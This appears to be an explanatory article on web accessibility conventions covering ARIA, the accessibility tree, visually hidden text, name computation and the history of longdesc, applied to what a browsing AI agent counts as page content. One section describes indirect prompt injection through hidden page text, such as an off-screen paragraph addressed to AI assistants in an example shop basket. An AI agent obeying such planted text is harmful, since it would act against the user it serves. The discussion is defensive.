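# What Web Accessibility Conventions Teach About What an AI Agent Should Treat as Visible

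## What does it mean for part of a web page to be hidden, and from whom?

Web accessibility is the practice of building web pages that disabled people can use. Much of it consists of conventions about which text a sighted person sees, which text a blind person hears, and how an author can make the two differ on purpose. A page nearly always contains more text than any one visitor receives. The extra text includes labels for people who cannot see the icons, the contents of unopened menus, and programmers' notes to each other. AI systems that browse the web for a user can often read all of it, so their developers have to decide how much to treat as part of the page.

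### How a browser builds a page

A page arrives from the server as HTML, a text file in which tags mark the headings, paragraphs, links and buttons. *Populating the page*, from MDN, a web developer reference hosted by Mozilla, describes how the browser then displays it. The browser parses the HTML into the DOM (Document Object Model), a tree in which nested elements are children of the elements that contain them. It parses the page's style rules, written in CSS, into a separate structure. Then it combines the two into a render tree, works out the size and position of every box in that tree, and paints the boxes as pixels.

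The browser leaves out some of the page when it combines the DOM and the styles into a render tree. Grigorik (2014), in *Render-tree Construction, Layout, and Paint*, lists what is omitted: scripts, metadata tags, and any element that a style rule sets to display:none. Flavio Copes' *The rendering pipeline* points out that an omitted element stays in the DOM, where a script can find it, but takes no part in layout or painting. A stylesheet can also add content that no DOM node holds, such as a euro sign in front of a price. A program that reads only the DOM can therefore miss things that people see and pick up things that they don't.

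The render tree also doesn't exactly match what a person sees, since it includes a box for a paragraph positioned ten thousand pixels to the left of the screen. The glossary to *Examples of Included in the accessibility tree*, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body that publishes the web's standards, gives a better test. It counts content as visible if making it fully transparent would change a pixel that is on screen or could be scrolled into view. A paragraph at the bottom of a long page passes this test, but white text on a white background does not. "Rendered" is best taken to mean drawn so that a sighted person can see it.

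The browser also builds an accessibility tree for assistive technology, which is any tool that helps a disabled person use a computer, such as a screen reader, magnifier or switch control. W3C's *Core Accessibility API Mappings 1.1* (2017) describes this tree as roughly a subset of the DOM and says the browser generally trims whatever it can from it. Each object in the tree has a name, a role, a state and sometimes a longer description, according to MDN's *Accessibility tree*. The Scottish Government's *Document Object Model and the Accessibility Tree* gives the example of a button that reads "Post Comment". Its role is button, its name is Post Comment and its state is focusable, meaning that a keyboard user can land on it. Text in the accessibility tree is "exposed", which means a screen reader can announce it.

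### Screen readers, ARIA and web agents

A screen reader is software that reads a page aloud or sends it to a braille display. Early assistive technology had to guess what was on the screen: a row of labels near the top of a window was probably a menu, and a label with a border was probably a button. W3C uses these examples to explain why operating systems later added accessibility interfaces, which let programs identify their controls directly. Most, but not all, people who use screen readers are blind. *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results*, from the accessibility organisation WebAIM (Web Accessibility In Mind), is based on 1,780 responses collected in July and August 2026. Of the respondents, 83.2% reported blindness and 18.0% low vision, with some reporting both. WebAIM did not control the sample, so the figures are only a rough guide to the wider population.

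ARIA (Accessible Rich Internet Applications) is the W3C's set of HTML attributes that change the accessibility tree without changing what the browser draws. It became necessary when developers began building menus and buttons out of generic elements and scripts. Such a menu can look and behave like a menu on screen even though nothing in the HTML identifies it as one. ARIA lets the author add the missing role. The author can also use aria-label to give an element an accessible name, the short text a screen reader uses to announce it, or aria-hidden to remove an element from the accessibility tree while leaving it on the screen.

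A web agent, the newer kind of reader, is an AI system that reads web pages and acts on them for a user. Web agents range from chatbots that look things up to systems that click through a checkout. *Build agent-friendly websites*, a guide by Kulikowski and More on Google's site for web developers, lists three ways an agent can take in a page: a screenshot, the raw HTML and the accessibility tree. Many agents combine them. OpenAI tells site owners in *Publishers and Developers* that its ChatGPT Atlas browser relies on the same ARIA labels and roles that support screen readers. So AI systems now use structures that browser makers built for disabled people, and the two audiences overlap. In the WebAIM survey, 40.6% of respondents said they commonly use AI for guidance in doing an online task, and 37.1% for summaries of pages or documents.

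Agents bring a risk that screen readers never posed. In indirect prompt injection, someone places text in outside content so that an AI system reading it takes it for an instruction. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) says this works because these systems put the developer's instructions and the contents of someone else's web page into a single stretch of natural language, with no reliable boundary between them. An agent may therefore act on an odd sentence on a shopping site that a person hearing it could ignore. Hidden text lets an attacker address the agent without the user noticing, which is presumably why about 70% of the injections in that study were in parts of the HTML that browsers never render.

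### Four ways for text to be on a page

*Inclusively Hidden* (O'Hara, 2017) sorts hidden content into three kinds: hidden from everyone, hidden from sight only, and hidden from assistive technology only. A short CSS-Tricks notice of the article, also titled *Inclusively Hidden*, sums up the topic with the question "hidden for whom?" Together with ordinary text, which is hidden from nobody, these kinds form a two-by-two table, with one dimension for whether content is hidden from sight and the other for whether it is hidden from assistive technology.

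| | Exposed (a screen reader can announce it) | Not exposed |
|---|---|---|
| **Rendered (a sighted person can see it)** | Ordinary text, links and headings | An element marked aria-hidden; text drawn in a canvas |
| **Not rendered** | Alt text on an image; an aria-label; visually hidden text | Elements set to display:none; HTML comments; metadata such as a page description |

A canvas is a rectangle in which a script paints pixels directly. Words painted there look like any others on screen, but the page has no elements for them that the browser could expose. The developer can put substitute content inside the canvas element, and HeydonWorks' *The canvas element* stresses that the developer must then keep it in step with the picture. In a GitHub discussion of the HTML standard, a developer cites the cell grid of Google Sheets as an interface painted in a canvas, with invisible elements added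 to make it accessible.

Visually hidden text is styled so that it does not appear on screen but stays in the accessibility tree. WebAIM's *CSS in Action* gives the usual method, which shrinks the element to a single pixel and moves it far off the left edge, under the class name sr-only (for "screen reader only"). Neither the class name nor the author's purpose affects how the browser handles the text. WebAIM recommends the technique only for the rare cases where something is obvious visually but not when read aloud, partly because many screen reader users have some sight, and what they see and hear should normally agree. The table's rows and columns therefore describe channels, and one person may well be using both.

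Even text set to display:none can reach a screen reader if another element uses it as a name or description.

The table also describes a page at one moment. As O'Hara notes, tab panels, pop-up windows and slide-out menus start out hidden from everyone and become available to everyone when the user opens them. 18F's *Hidden content*, a US government guide, recommends display:none for this purpose in collapsing menus. Until someone presses the button, the menu's contents are neither rendered nor exposed, which puts them in the same cell as a programmer's comment. But the menu has a button that leads to its contents, while nothing on the page leads to a comment. A well-built menu button is itself rendered and exposed, and its state in the accessibility tree is "collapsed", so sighted and blind visitors can both tell that there is something to open. A "skip to main content" link changes less,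 because it is often hidden only visually until a keyboard user reaches it.

### A shop basket

Suppose an online shop's basket page has seven pieces of text that matter to a customer or to an AI agent shopping for that customer.

| Text on the basket page | Rendered? | Exposed? |
|---|---|---|
| The current price of the goods | Yes | Yes |
| The aria-label "Remove item" on a button that shows only a bin icon | No | Yes |
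| The visually hidden word "Was" before a struck-out price | No | Yes |
| A service charge marked aria-hidden | Yes | No |
| The returns policy, in a closed panel | Not until opened | Not until opened |
| An HTML comment | No | No |
| A free-standing off-screen paragraph addressed to AI assistants | No | Yes |

Sighted customers can recognise the bin icon, but customers who can't see it need its label, which is why a page includes text that the screen does not show. Chrome for Developers' *Accessibility for agents* warns that missing labels can stop agents, as well as people with visual disabilities, from completing a task.

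The word "Was" is there because screen readers often don't announce that a price is struck through. Web Axe's *Strikethrough Accessibility* compares several ways of marking up an old price next to a new one. With the plain HTML element for struck-out text, only two screen readers, NVDA and TalkBack, passed the test. With an added ARIA role that means "deletion", VoiceOver on iOS passed too. When Web Axe put visually hidden words before each price, every screen reader passed. Stanford University gives its web authors similar advice, and a piece of code on GitHub adds the hidden words "Original price was:" to sale prices in WooCommerce, a widely used shop system. Hidden text of this kind is ordinary good practice, and an agent that shops will often encounter it.

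The service charge is harder to excuse. Marking a visible price aria-hidden can be honest. *Price vocalization*, from the telecoms company Orange's accessibility guidelines, suggests doing so where a screen reader would garble the symbols, and adds visually hidden text that gives the price in a form the software can pronounce. That meets the condition in MDN's *ARIA* reference, which allows authors to consider removing visible content from the accessibility tree only when assistive technology still gets an equivalent. The basket page has no equivalent, so a blind customer never hears of a charge that sighted customers can see, whether the shop intended this or a developer was careless. Orange's example and the basket page use the same attribute, so an agent would have to look for the replacement text to tell them apart.

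The paragraph addressed to AI assistants might be a harmless summary of the shop's delivery areas or an attempt to steer the agent's purchase. Either way, it has the same place in the table as "Was", and the same few lines of CSS can put both there. A screen reader would announce it to any blind customer who reached that point in the page, so it is not a secret channel between the shop and the machine. The comment, by contrast, does not reach any customer by an ordinary route.

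Suppose an agent has to find out from this page what the customer will pay and on what terms the shop accepts returns. If it counts only exposed text, it misses the service charge and includes the paragraph. If it counts only rendered text, it excludes the paragraph but also loses "Was" and the label on the bin, so it has to interpret a line and a picture instead. Under either rule, it learns nothing about returns until it opens the panel. The raw HTML may well contain all seven items, but the style rules that hide some of them are often in a separate file, so an agent reading only the HTML can't always tell which items a customer would encounter.

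The table alone is not enough to decide which of the seven the agent should count as part of the page, because a helpful label is in the same cell as a possible attack, and the shop's returns policy is in the same cell as a comment.

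## How does a browser decide what a screen reader is told?

What a browser tells a screen reader depends on published rules, most of them in three W3C documents. *Accessible Rich Internet Applications (WAI-ARIA) 1.2* defines the ARIA attributes and limits how web authors may use them. *Core Accessibility API Mappings* describes how browsers turn elements into objects in the accessibility tree. *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2*, a working draft dated 23 March 2026, gives the procedure for finding each object's name. In all three, "must" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation that allows exceptions for good reason, and "may" a permission.

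### What stays out of the tree

The mappings document from W3C outlines how to build the tree in five steps:

1. Include elements according to the rules of HTML, which cover headings, links, buttons and so on.
2. Include elements that carry ARIA roles or other ARIA attributes.
3. Exclude hidden elements, together with everything inside them.
4. Exclude elements that exist only for layout, but generally keep their text.
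5. Put back certain things that a user can focus or operate, if an earlier step removed them.

The browser makes most of its decisions about hidden text at the third step. If an author hides an element with display:none, visibility:hidden or HTML's hidden attribute, the browser must not put it in the tree. Browsers should also leave out elements marked aria-hidden, but they are not required to, which allows the exceptions described below.

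The methods also differ in whether content inside a hidden element can be made visible again. A paragraph inside a visibility:hidden block can return to both the screen and the accessibility tree by setting its own visibility to visible. By contrast, W3C's website test rule *Element with aria-hidden has no content in sequential focus navigation* notes that aria-hidden="false" has no effect inside an element marked aria-hidden="true". The rule also explains that the HTML standard only suggests implementing the hidden attribute through display:none. All modern browsers follow this suggestion, so a stylesheet that sets a different display value can make the element reappear while the attribute is still in the HTML. A program that reads the raw HTML and skips everything marked "hidden" could therefore discard text that every visitor sees.

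The newer inert attribute stops a user from clicking, typing into or tabbing to an element and its contents, though it normally leaves them on the screen. Browsers also remove inert content from the accessibility tree. WAI-ARIA recommends making the rest of a page inert while a dialog box is open, so that the user can't reach the content behind it.

The other attribute, hidden="until-found", hides text until the browser's find-in-page search matches something in it. Browsers implement this with the style content-visibility:hidden, and the March draft counts text under that style as hidden. A closed FAQ answer can therefore be searchable even though a screen reader moving through the page skips it.

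Other ways of making text invisible have no effect on the tree. Under the March draft, text with an opacity of zero does not count as hidden, because users can still select and copy it and browsers still expose it. Text off screen or behind another object is not considered hidden either. No exclusion rule covers colour or type size, so white text on a white background and type too small to read both stay in the tree.

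| Method | Can a sighted person see it? | Is it in the accessibility tree? |
|---|---|---|
| display:none, or the hidden attribute | No | No |
| visibility:hidden | No, though it still takes up space | No |
| hidden="until-found" | Not until a search finds it | Not until a search finds it |
| aria-hidden | Yes | No, with exceptions for focus |
| inert | Yes | No |
| Opacity of zero | No | Yes |
| Position off screen or behind something | No | Yes |
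| Text in the background colour, or tiny type | Not in practice | Yes |

Browsers check whether the author used a feature that formally means "hidden", without testing whether anyone could see the result. The documents don't explain why, but the approach is sensible because whether a person can read pale or tiny text depends on the screen, the zoom level and any contrast settings, all of which a low-vision user may well have changed. As a result, the off-screen paragraph addressed to AI assistants is in the accessibility tree like any other paragraph.

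WAI-ARIA defines a hidden element as one that is "not visible, perceivable, or interactive to any user", but also counts anything marked aria-hidden as hidden, even a service charge displayed in large black type. "Hidden" in these documents is therefore a technical status and a poor guide to what people can see.

### When may an author use aria-hidden?

WAI-ARIA allows authors to use aria-hidden to hide visible content from assistive technology only to improve the experience of its users, by removing redundant or extraneous material. Authors must also make sure that the same or equivalent meaning and functionality remains exposed. MDN lists decorative icons, repeated text, and collapsed or off-screen menus as the usual legitimate cases.

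The basket's service charge fails both conditions.

Even replacement text that nearly matches the visible text can cause trouble. W3C describes a link that reads "Go to checkout" on the screen but "Check out now" in the accessibility tree. A sighted person who controls the computer by voice because of limited use of their hands may say the words on the screen and find that nothing happens. If a support technician on the phone asks a blind customer to find the "Go to checkout" link, the customer's search for "Go to" finds nothing. W3C therefore advises "extreme caution" and asks web authors to consider a wide range of disabilities before hiding visible content from assistive technology.

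These conditions apply to authors, and a browser can't enforce them. It can't judge whether two passages are equivalent or whether an author was trying to help, so it removes the element from the accessibility tree either way. In a code review about preparing pages for AI, Leventhal (2026), in *[APC] Obey aria-hidden*, a Chromium developer wrote, "ARIA doesn't drive behavior, it describes author intent." An agent would do best to read the attribute as the author's claim that people using the accessibility tree lose nothing without this content. That claim is usually true on a well-built site, but it is false on the basket page.

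### What happens when focus lands on something hidden?

ARIA changes only the accessibility tree, so a button with aria-hidden still works, and the Tab key can still reach it. A blind user can therefore land on a control that the screen reader can't announce because it has no object in the tree. This fails W3C's test rule.

Browser makers have disagreed for years about how far to repair such mistakes. Mozilla's Firefox developers first tried gentler treatments of aria-hidden, such as keeping the objects but marking them as hidden. Those treatments raised performance and stability concerns, and Apple's accessibility interface had no good equivalent, so Firefox couldn't support aria-hidden for users of VoiceOver, the Mac's screen reader. The alternative was to remove the whole branch from the tree, as most browsers already did. The developers knew that this could make users lose track of the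 focus, but one of them judged that the simplicity was probably worth it, since keeping a site accessible is its author's responsibility.

A later Firefox bug report by aaronlev, *Removing hidden focusable elements from accessibility tree breaks twitch.tv, vanguard.com*, describes the problems this caused. When a user opened the login dialog on the video site Twitch and tabbed through the fields, the NVDA screen reader read nothing aloud. The same problem appeared on the website of Vanguard, an investment company, when a customer tried to add a bank account. Chrome had recently begun putting focusable elements back into the tree to handle such cases.

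A Firefox developer was reluctant to copy Chrome. The change appeared to break the ARIA specification, and Firefox had switched to cutting the tree partly because of complaints that it wasn't following that specification. The change would also help only people who navigate with the Tab key. They would hear each field but couldn't read the text around it, and people who navigate with a screen reader's other commands might never discover the fields.

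The ARIA working group then tried to change the specification. It agreed to keep focusable elements in the accessibility tree even if they were marked aria-hidden, because too many authors were hiding them by accident, according to *AX* (Craig, 2021), a bug report for Safari's engine, WebKit. Someone objected three days after the report, and WebKit adopted a narrower version of the change that exposed such an element only while it had focus.

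By April 2026 browser makers had agreed on a stronger rule, which Mazzoni (2026) describes in *AX*. A page gets one animation frame, about a sixtieth of a second on most screens, to move the focus somewhere else. If it doesn't, the browser ignores aria-hidden for that region from then on. This partly addresses the Firefox developer's complaint, because the text around the field also becomes available to the screen reader again and stays available. WebKit adopted the change on 20 April. The working group's minutes from three days later, W3C's *ARIA WG* (2026), record that Chromium already did a version of this and that the specification text still needed updating.

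The short delay allows for a legitimate technique in which a dialog has an invisible element at each end. When one of these elements receives focus, it immediately moves the focus back inside the dialog, so that a keyboard user doesn't tab out by accident. W3C's test rule accepts these elements too, but allows them a full second to move the focus, a limit W3C acknowledges is arbitrary.

Web developers mostly learn of the new behaviour from a message in the browser's console. A user of Ionic, a toolkit for building apps, posted the message in the forum thread *Ionic capacitor using blocked aria-hidden issue*. It begins "Blocked aria-hidden on an element because its descendant retained focus" and suggests using inert instead, which also prevents focus. Rajani (2025), in *The aria-hidden causes Chrome and Edge error within the Popup Animation Container*, reported a similar error from Kendo UI,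 a commercial set of interface components, so the mistake also occurs in code that many sites share.

Browsers also ignore aria-hidden when an author puts it on the html or body element, because it would hide the whole page from screen readers. The Firefox bug report by scottaohara, *Ignore use of aria-hidden=true on root doc elements*, says that ARIA's editors were making this a requirement, and Firefox has followed it since version 139. The next edition, ARIA 1.3, was still a draft in late May 2026, when the working group was planning to publish another draft, according to its minutes (W3C, 2026).

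None of these repairs would help with the service charge, because they apply when a control takes focus or the whole page disappears, and the charge is plain text that never receives focus. The repairs also make the tree depend on what has happened since the page loaded. An agent that presses Tab can add a region to the tree that was missing when it first read the page.

### How does an element get its name?

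Once an element is in the tree, the browser has to give it a name. The March draft sets out the sources in order of priority:

1. **aria-labelledby**, which lists the identifiers of other elements on the page. The browser takes the text of each in turn and joins them with spaces.
2. **aria-label**, which contains the name itself.
3. **HTML's own labels**, such as the label element for a form field or the alt text of an image.
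4. **The element's contents**, for roles such as buttons and links that allow it. The browser collects text from everything inside, including text that a stylesheet adds.
5. **The title attribute**, which usually appears as a tooltip.

The browser stops at the first source that produces any text. On the basket page, the bin button has no words inside it, so its aria-label supplies the name "Remove item". An aria-label also overrides any words inside a button. If a button shows "Buy" and its aria-label is "Start monthly plan", a screen reader announces "Start monthly plan" instead of "Buy". The accessibility criterion Label in Name is meant to prevent such mismatches. WAI-ARIA also advises authors to use aria-labelledby whenever a suitable label is already on the page, which makes it more likely that everyone gets the same words.

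Some roles can't have names. WAI-ARIA prohibits aria-label and aria-labelledby on paragraphs, generic containers and several kinds of inline text, including deletions, and the name computation returns nothing for them. This helps to explain why the "Was" in the basket is visually hidden text. A struck-out price has the deletion role, so the shop can't properly attach the word with aria-label and has to put it on the page as text.

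An element can also have a description, which a screen reader typically announces after the name. Password rules are a common example. The browser looks for a description first in aria-describedby, which works like aria-labelledby, then in aria-description, then in certain HTML features, and finally in a title it hasn't already used for the name. For descriptions, the browser stops at the first source that applies, even if that source is empty.

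### Hidden text that another element points to

Before consulting any of these sources, the browser checks whether the text is hidden. Hidden text normally contributes an empty string. The draft makes an exception for text reached through aria-labelledby or aria-describedby "where the node directly referenced by that relation was hidden". The same exception applies to hidden HTML labels. A later draft, which W3C published on 20 May, keeps this wording.

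A W3C example has two headings. The first reads "ACT rules" and has display:none, so it is neither on the screen nor in the accessibility tree. The second reads "Accessibility Conformance Testing rules" and is visible, but its aria-labelledby points to the hidden one. A sighted visitor reads the long version, while a screen reader gets "ACT rules" as the heading's name. W3C notes that an element removed from the tree can still raise concerns, because users can still receive it indirectly.

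For years it was unclear how much of a hidden element such a reference included. *Accessible name computation in Chromium chapter III*, by an engineer at Igalia, a company that works on browser code, gives a test case in which browsers gave different results. A text field's aria-labelledby points to a block with visibility:hidden, which contains four letters, each in a different situation.

| Letter | Its situation inside the hidden block | WebKit | Firefox | Chrome |
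|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | In an element marked aria-hidden | Left out | Included | Left out |
| b | In an element with its own visibility:hidden | Left out | Included | Included |
| c | In an element with no hiding of its own | Left out | Included | Included |
| d | Directly in the block | Included | Included | Included |

The field was therefore named "d" in WebKit, "abcd" in Firefox and "bcd" in Chrome. The specification at the time exempted hidden text only if a reference pointed to it directly. WebKit's result fits a strict reading of that rule, in which the block's own text counts because the reference points to the block, but the elements inside it do not. Firefox and Chrome also included text from elements inside the block, but they differed over aria-hidden.

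In Igalia's account, the original intention was apparently to include everything in the block except what the author had hidden separately. That would give "cd", which none of the three browsers produced. It would also have been hard to implement. An element's contents inherit its visibility, so b and c both have the value "hidden", b from its own style and c from the block's. Browsers discard the record of where the value came from early on to save work, and recovering it wasn't practical.

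The working group then discussed innerText, a standard property that returns an element's text roughly as it appears on the page. A simple rule would have been to use innerText whenever the reference pointed to a hidden element, and the Igalia engineer built a prototype in Chromium. But innerText treats the two main ways of hiding text differently. An element with display:none has no box in the page layout, and innerText returns all the text inside an element without a box. An element with visibility:hidden keeps its box, so innerText returns only visible text, which in this case is nothing. The test field would have got no name from the block, and neither would controls labelled this way on existing sites. The group considered that too large a change from existing behaviour.

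They decided to specify what most browsers already did, which was to include the whole hidden block and everything nested inside it. They still had to decide whether to include the letter a. The engineer first tried to write a rule under which aria-hidden would still remove it, as in Chrome and WebKit. That rule needed extra steps and more than one meaning of "hidden", and the engineer and colleagues never submitted it. The simpler text they submitted treats all ways of hiding alike, so the correct answer is now "abcd", as in Firefox. Igalia changed Chromium to match.

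Oddly, this rule means that revealing part of a label can shorten the name. If the test page's outer block is made visible and nothing else changes, the reference no longer points to something hidden, so the exception doesn't apply. The browser then skips a and b as usual, and the name shrinks from "abcd" to "cd". An agent's developer who wants to know what a screen reader user hears should take the name from the browser, because a home-made version of the procedure could easily get cases like this wrong.

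When a browser follows an aria-labelledby reference, it ignores any further aria-labelledby it meets. The referenced text also loses its structure. Carlson (2012), in *Accessibility API Mappings*, a proposal to W3C, explains that when a reference points to a visible element, both elements are in the tree, and assistive technology can offer to take the user from one to the other. If the referenced element is hidden, the user gets only a plain string attached to the control, so a link inside the hidden text becomes ordinary words that can't be followed. Carlson says this is deliberate, because otherwise keyboard users would tab into hidden links and lose sight of where they were.

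On the basket page, the shop could put its returns period in a sentence hidden with display:none and point to it from the payment button with aria-describedby. A screen reader could then announce that sentence along with the button. The HTML comment can never be announced this way, because it isn't an element and has no identifier to point to.

A reference attaches the hidden sentence to a particular control, where a screen reader user can come across it too. It doesn't prove good faith, because whoever can write the hidden sentence can usually write the attribute that points to it. Under the standards, an explicit link from an exposed element can bring hidden text into the page, and an agent can adopt the same principle.

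## Why do web authors write text that only screen readers receive?

Sighted people learn things from a page's layout that its words leave out. An empty box next to a search button is obviously a search field, and a row of small links above an article shows which part of the site it belongs to. A screen reader turns the page into a sequence, so its user may hear only an unnamed text box and then several links with no clear purpose. WebAIM suggests giving the box a hidden label such as "Search terms". On its own site, it puts the hidden words "You are here:" before the row of links.

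### What the hidden words are for

An author can name an icon button, like the bin in the shop basket, with aria-label or with visually hidden text inside the button. Ben Myers, in *The Web Needs a Native .visually-hidden*, favours hidden text because translation software probably won't translate ARIA attributes. If the bin is named with aria-label, a French screen reader user whose browser translates the basket page might still hear "Remove item" in English.

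Orange suggests marking the symbols in a price as aria-hidden and giving screen readers visually hidden words instead. Myers does the same for a rating drawn as three filled stars and two empty ones, with the hidden text "3 out of 5 stars". Developers often do this for abbreviations and times too, though Myers warns that the spoken version shouldn't differ much from the visible one.

Vague links such as "Learn more" cause trouble because screen readers can list all the links on a page. If a shop shows twelve products, each with a "Learn more" link, the list has twelve identical entries. Web authors usually fix this by adding hidden words to each link, such as "about the blue kettle". WebAIM (2025) found vague link text such as "click here" or "more" on 13.7% of the million home pages it surveyed.

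O'Hara points out that Facebook's home screen has a main heading that only assistive technology receives. Sighted visitors can tell which page they are on from the highlighted menu item, but screen reader users mostly navigate a page by its headings.

Status messages need a different mechanism. When a customer removes an item, the total changes elsewhere on the page, and a blind customer has no reason to check it. Many sites therefore keep an empty, visually hidden live region, an element whose changes a screen reader announces without the user having to move to it. A script then writes "Item removed" into the region. HTTP Archive's *Accessibility* (2025), a chapter of its yearly Web Almanac, reports that about a third of sites used the aria-live attribute in 2025. An agent that reads the page only once, as it loads, will usually find such a region empty.

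Skip links are an exception because they mainly serve sighted people who use a keyboard. Without one, they may have to press Tab dozens of times to get past a menu. The link has to appear on screen when it receives keyboard focus, or they can't tell what pressing Enter will do.

O'Hara regards nearly all of this text as a repair for something missing from the design or the browser. Nobody would need skip links if browsers had a command for jumping to the main part of a page, or hidden words after "Learn more" if designers made each article's title the link. O'Hara has often recommended visually hidden text but calls it a technique "I would rather never recommend again".

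Sighted people can encounter this text too, despite the class name sr-only, and an author who uses the technique honestly has no reason to mind. As Myers notes, the text also appears in browsers' reader modes and in RSS readers, which strip out the site's styles. It can match a search within the page or be included in text that a sighted person copies.

### From image replacement to a one-pixel box

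Around 2003, designers wanted headings in typefaces that browsers couldn't yet load. They wrote the heading as ordinary text, hid it with display:none, and showed a picture of the same words as a background image. This was called image replacement, and designers thought it was accessible because the words were still in the HTML. The accessibility writer Joe Clark tested it with screen readers and found that they generally skipped the hidden words. Background images have no alt text, so blind visitors using those screen readers missed the headings.

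Bob Easton's answer was to leave the text displayed but position it far off the left edge of the screen, where screen readers still read it. The method spread widely, but Myers gives four reasons why accessibility specialists now discourage it:

- In languages that run from right to left, such as Arabic, a large offset to the left can create a huge empty area to scroll through.
- A screen magnifier that follows the reading position may jump to a blank part of the page.
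- Sighted people who use a screen reader often watch the outline around whatever it is reading, and the outline disappears.
- On a phone, blind people explore a page by dragging a finger across it, and they can't touch something off screen.

The method that replaced it leaves the text roughly where it belongs, shrinks its box to a single pixel and clips that pixel from view. Myers reproduces a version by the developer Kitty Giraudel, which has ten CSS declarations.

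| Part of the rule | What it does |
|---|---|
| position: absolute | Takes the box out of the layout, so that it leaves no gap |
| width: 1px and height: 1px | Shrink the box without reducing it to nothing |
| overflow: hidden | Cuts off the words that spill out of the tiny box |
| clip: rect(0 0 0 0) | Cuts away the last pixel in older browsers |
| clip-path: inset(50%) | Does the same in current browsers, by trimming halfway in from every side |
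| white-space: nowrap | Keeps the words on one line |
| border: 0, padding: 0 and margin: -1px | Stop the box from taking up extra room, which could add scrollbars to a panel around it |

The box can't be zero pixels wide because, according to WebAIM, most screen readers skip text in a box of that size. The white-space line stops the one-pixel box from pushing every word onto its own line, which made some screen readers run the words together. Giraudel's rule stops applying while the element has keyboard focus or someone is pressing it, which makes a skip link appear.

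Myers describes the result as a bundle of hacks. Each line is meant to make the text as invisible as possible without meeting the conditions under which browsers remove content from the accessibility tree, and any line could fail if browsers changed those conditions. Home-made versions fail more easily. Myers found one that relied largely on transparent text, which would have reappeared for people with low vision who use forced-colours mode, because that mode replaces a site's colours with the user's own.

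The one-pixel box doesn't solve the touch problem either. O'Hara describes sites that draw their own checkbox and hide the real one with this rule. A phone user with some sight can see the drawn checkbox, but touching it does nothing because the real one is a single pixel somewhere else. O'Hara would therefore use the rule only for plain text and hide controls by other means.

Myers wants browsers to support a single declaration, `display: visually-hidden`, so that developers can stop copying snippets. O'Hara disagrees, partly because an official feature would take pressure off browser makers to fix the underlying gaps. O'Hara also expects people to misuse it, because some developers already ask whether they should stop hiding anything from screen readers so that blind users "have access to everything". Screen readers would then read out every closed menu. A single declaration would be easy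 for software to find, whereas at present a program has to recognise many variants of a ten-part rule, along with the off-screen styles that WebAIM still recommends.

### How far may the two versions differ?

WebAIM's rule that what people see and hear should normally agree also limits how much hidden text an author should write. WebAIM says long cues and instructions that only screen readers read out "usually do more harm than good". A listener can't skim past them as a sighted reader would.

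The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the W3C standard that most accessibility laws refer to, turn part of this advice into a requirement. Criterion 2.5.3, Label in Name, applies to any control with words on it. The control's accessible name must contain the words that people can see. The main beneficiaries are people who control a computer by voice. Here is how the criterion would apply to the shop's basket page:

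| What the button shows | Its accessible name | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pay now | Pay now, total £42 | Pass |
| Pay now | Complete your order | Fail, because the visible words are missing |
| Pay now | Pay £42 now | Fail, because other words split the visible ones |
| A bin icon | Remove item | The criterion doesn't apply, because the button shows no words |

Label in Name prohibits authors from replacing the visible words but lets them add more. A button that shows "Pay now" could have the name "Pay now and join our monthly plan" and still pass. The criterion covers only controls, so it doesn't apply to a free-standing paragraph or a price. A program could check it and catch some mismatches, but a pass is weak evidence that the rest of the name can be trusted.

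HTTP Archive found that nearly three in ten buttons took their names from aria-label in 2025, and it calls the growth in buttons with no matching visible label a concerning trend. Someone who controls the computer by voice and sees only a bin icon has to guess whether to say "delete", "remove" or "bin".

### What happened to longdesc?

Text that few people see can be wrong without anyone intending it. The best-documented case is longdesc, an HTML 4 attribute for complicated images such as charts. It held the address of a separate page with a full description, to supplement the short alt text.

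Mark Pilgrim's *The longdesc lottery* (2007) appeared on the blog of WHATWG, the group through which browser makers develop HTML. It used figures from Ian Hickson, who had analysed a sample of one billion images in Google's index that August. About 1.3 million of them, or 0.13%, had a longdesc attribute. Pilgrim removed 1.25 million of these, or about 96%, as obvious failures. Some were blank or didn't contain a valid address. Others led to the image itself, the page the user was already on, the front page of another site, or the same place as clicking the image.

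The remaining 50,000 included dead links, links to other images, one-line descriptions identical to the alt text, and pages that gave the size of the picture but not its contents. Pilgrim estimated that about 10,000 were useful, less than 1% of the images that had the attribute. The 96% figure is fairly reliable because it comes from mechanical checks. The estimate of 10,000 is less certain because it depends on a judgement of what counts as useful, and Pilgrim doesn't say how many examples were examined.

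Several people tried to check or dispute these figures:

- Sidwell looked at 62 pages with a longdesc and found two valid ones, neither of them useful.
- Jewett (2009), in *longdesc*, called the 99% misuse figure "at best debatable" and argued that low use was a good thing. Of 137 images on CNN's front page, at most one would have benefited from a long description.
- McCathie Nevile examined pages collected by Opera, a browser maker, about a year after Pilgrim's post. The picture was "probably as much as twice as good", a difference McCathie Nevile put within the margin of error.
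- The supporters behind *Objection to the Proposal: Zero Edit/Obsolete longdesc* documented more than 1,400 real examples that helped people.
- WebAIM (2019) found 12,051 longdesc attributes on 2,218 of a million home pages, and 49.7% of them were invalid.

These findings conflict less than the argument around them suggests. If Pilgrim was right, Hickson's sample alone contained around 10,000 useful descriptions, so supporters could easily collect 1,400. WebAIM's figure looks much better than Pilgrim's 96%, but its survey covered only home pages, and a valid address can still lead to a useless description. Even on the most favorable reading, a blind person who followed a longdesc in those years would usually not have found a useful description.

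Members of the HTML working groups said longdesc failed because nobody saw the descriptions. Someone on the WHATWG mailing list summarised the group's main view, which was that visible descriptions are more useful than invisible ones and that misuse in practice had ruined longdesc anyway. Hickson replied "Pretty much" in *Question regarding accessibility for img*. 456 Berea Street's *No longdesc attribute in HTML5* reported that the W3C's HTML Working Group decided in 2010 to leave the attribute out of HTML5.

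Apple's Edward O'Connor made the argument most fully in 2014, in a formal objection to a plan to bring longdesc back. O'Connor called longdesc "bolt-on" accessibility. An author who replaces a picture can see the new one, but the description is on another page and the author often forgets to update it. Readers were unlikely to report the error. Lawson points out that few browsers gave any sign that a description existed, and Pilgrim mentions a blind man in a user test who had never heard of longdesc until the tester told him.

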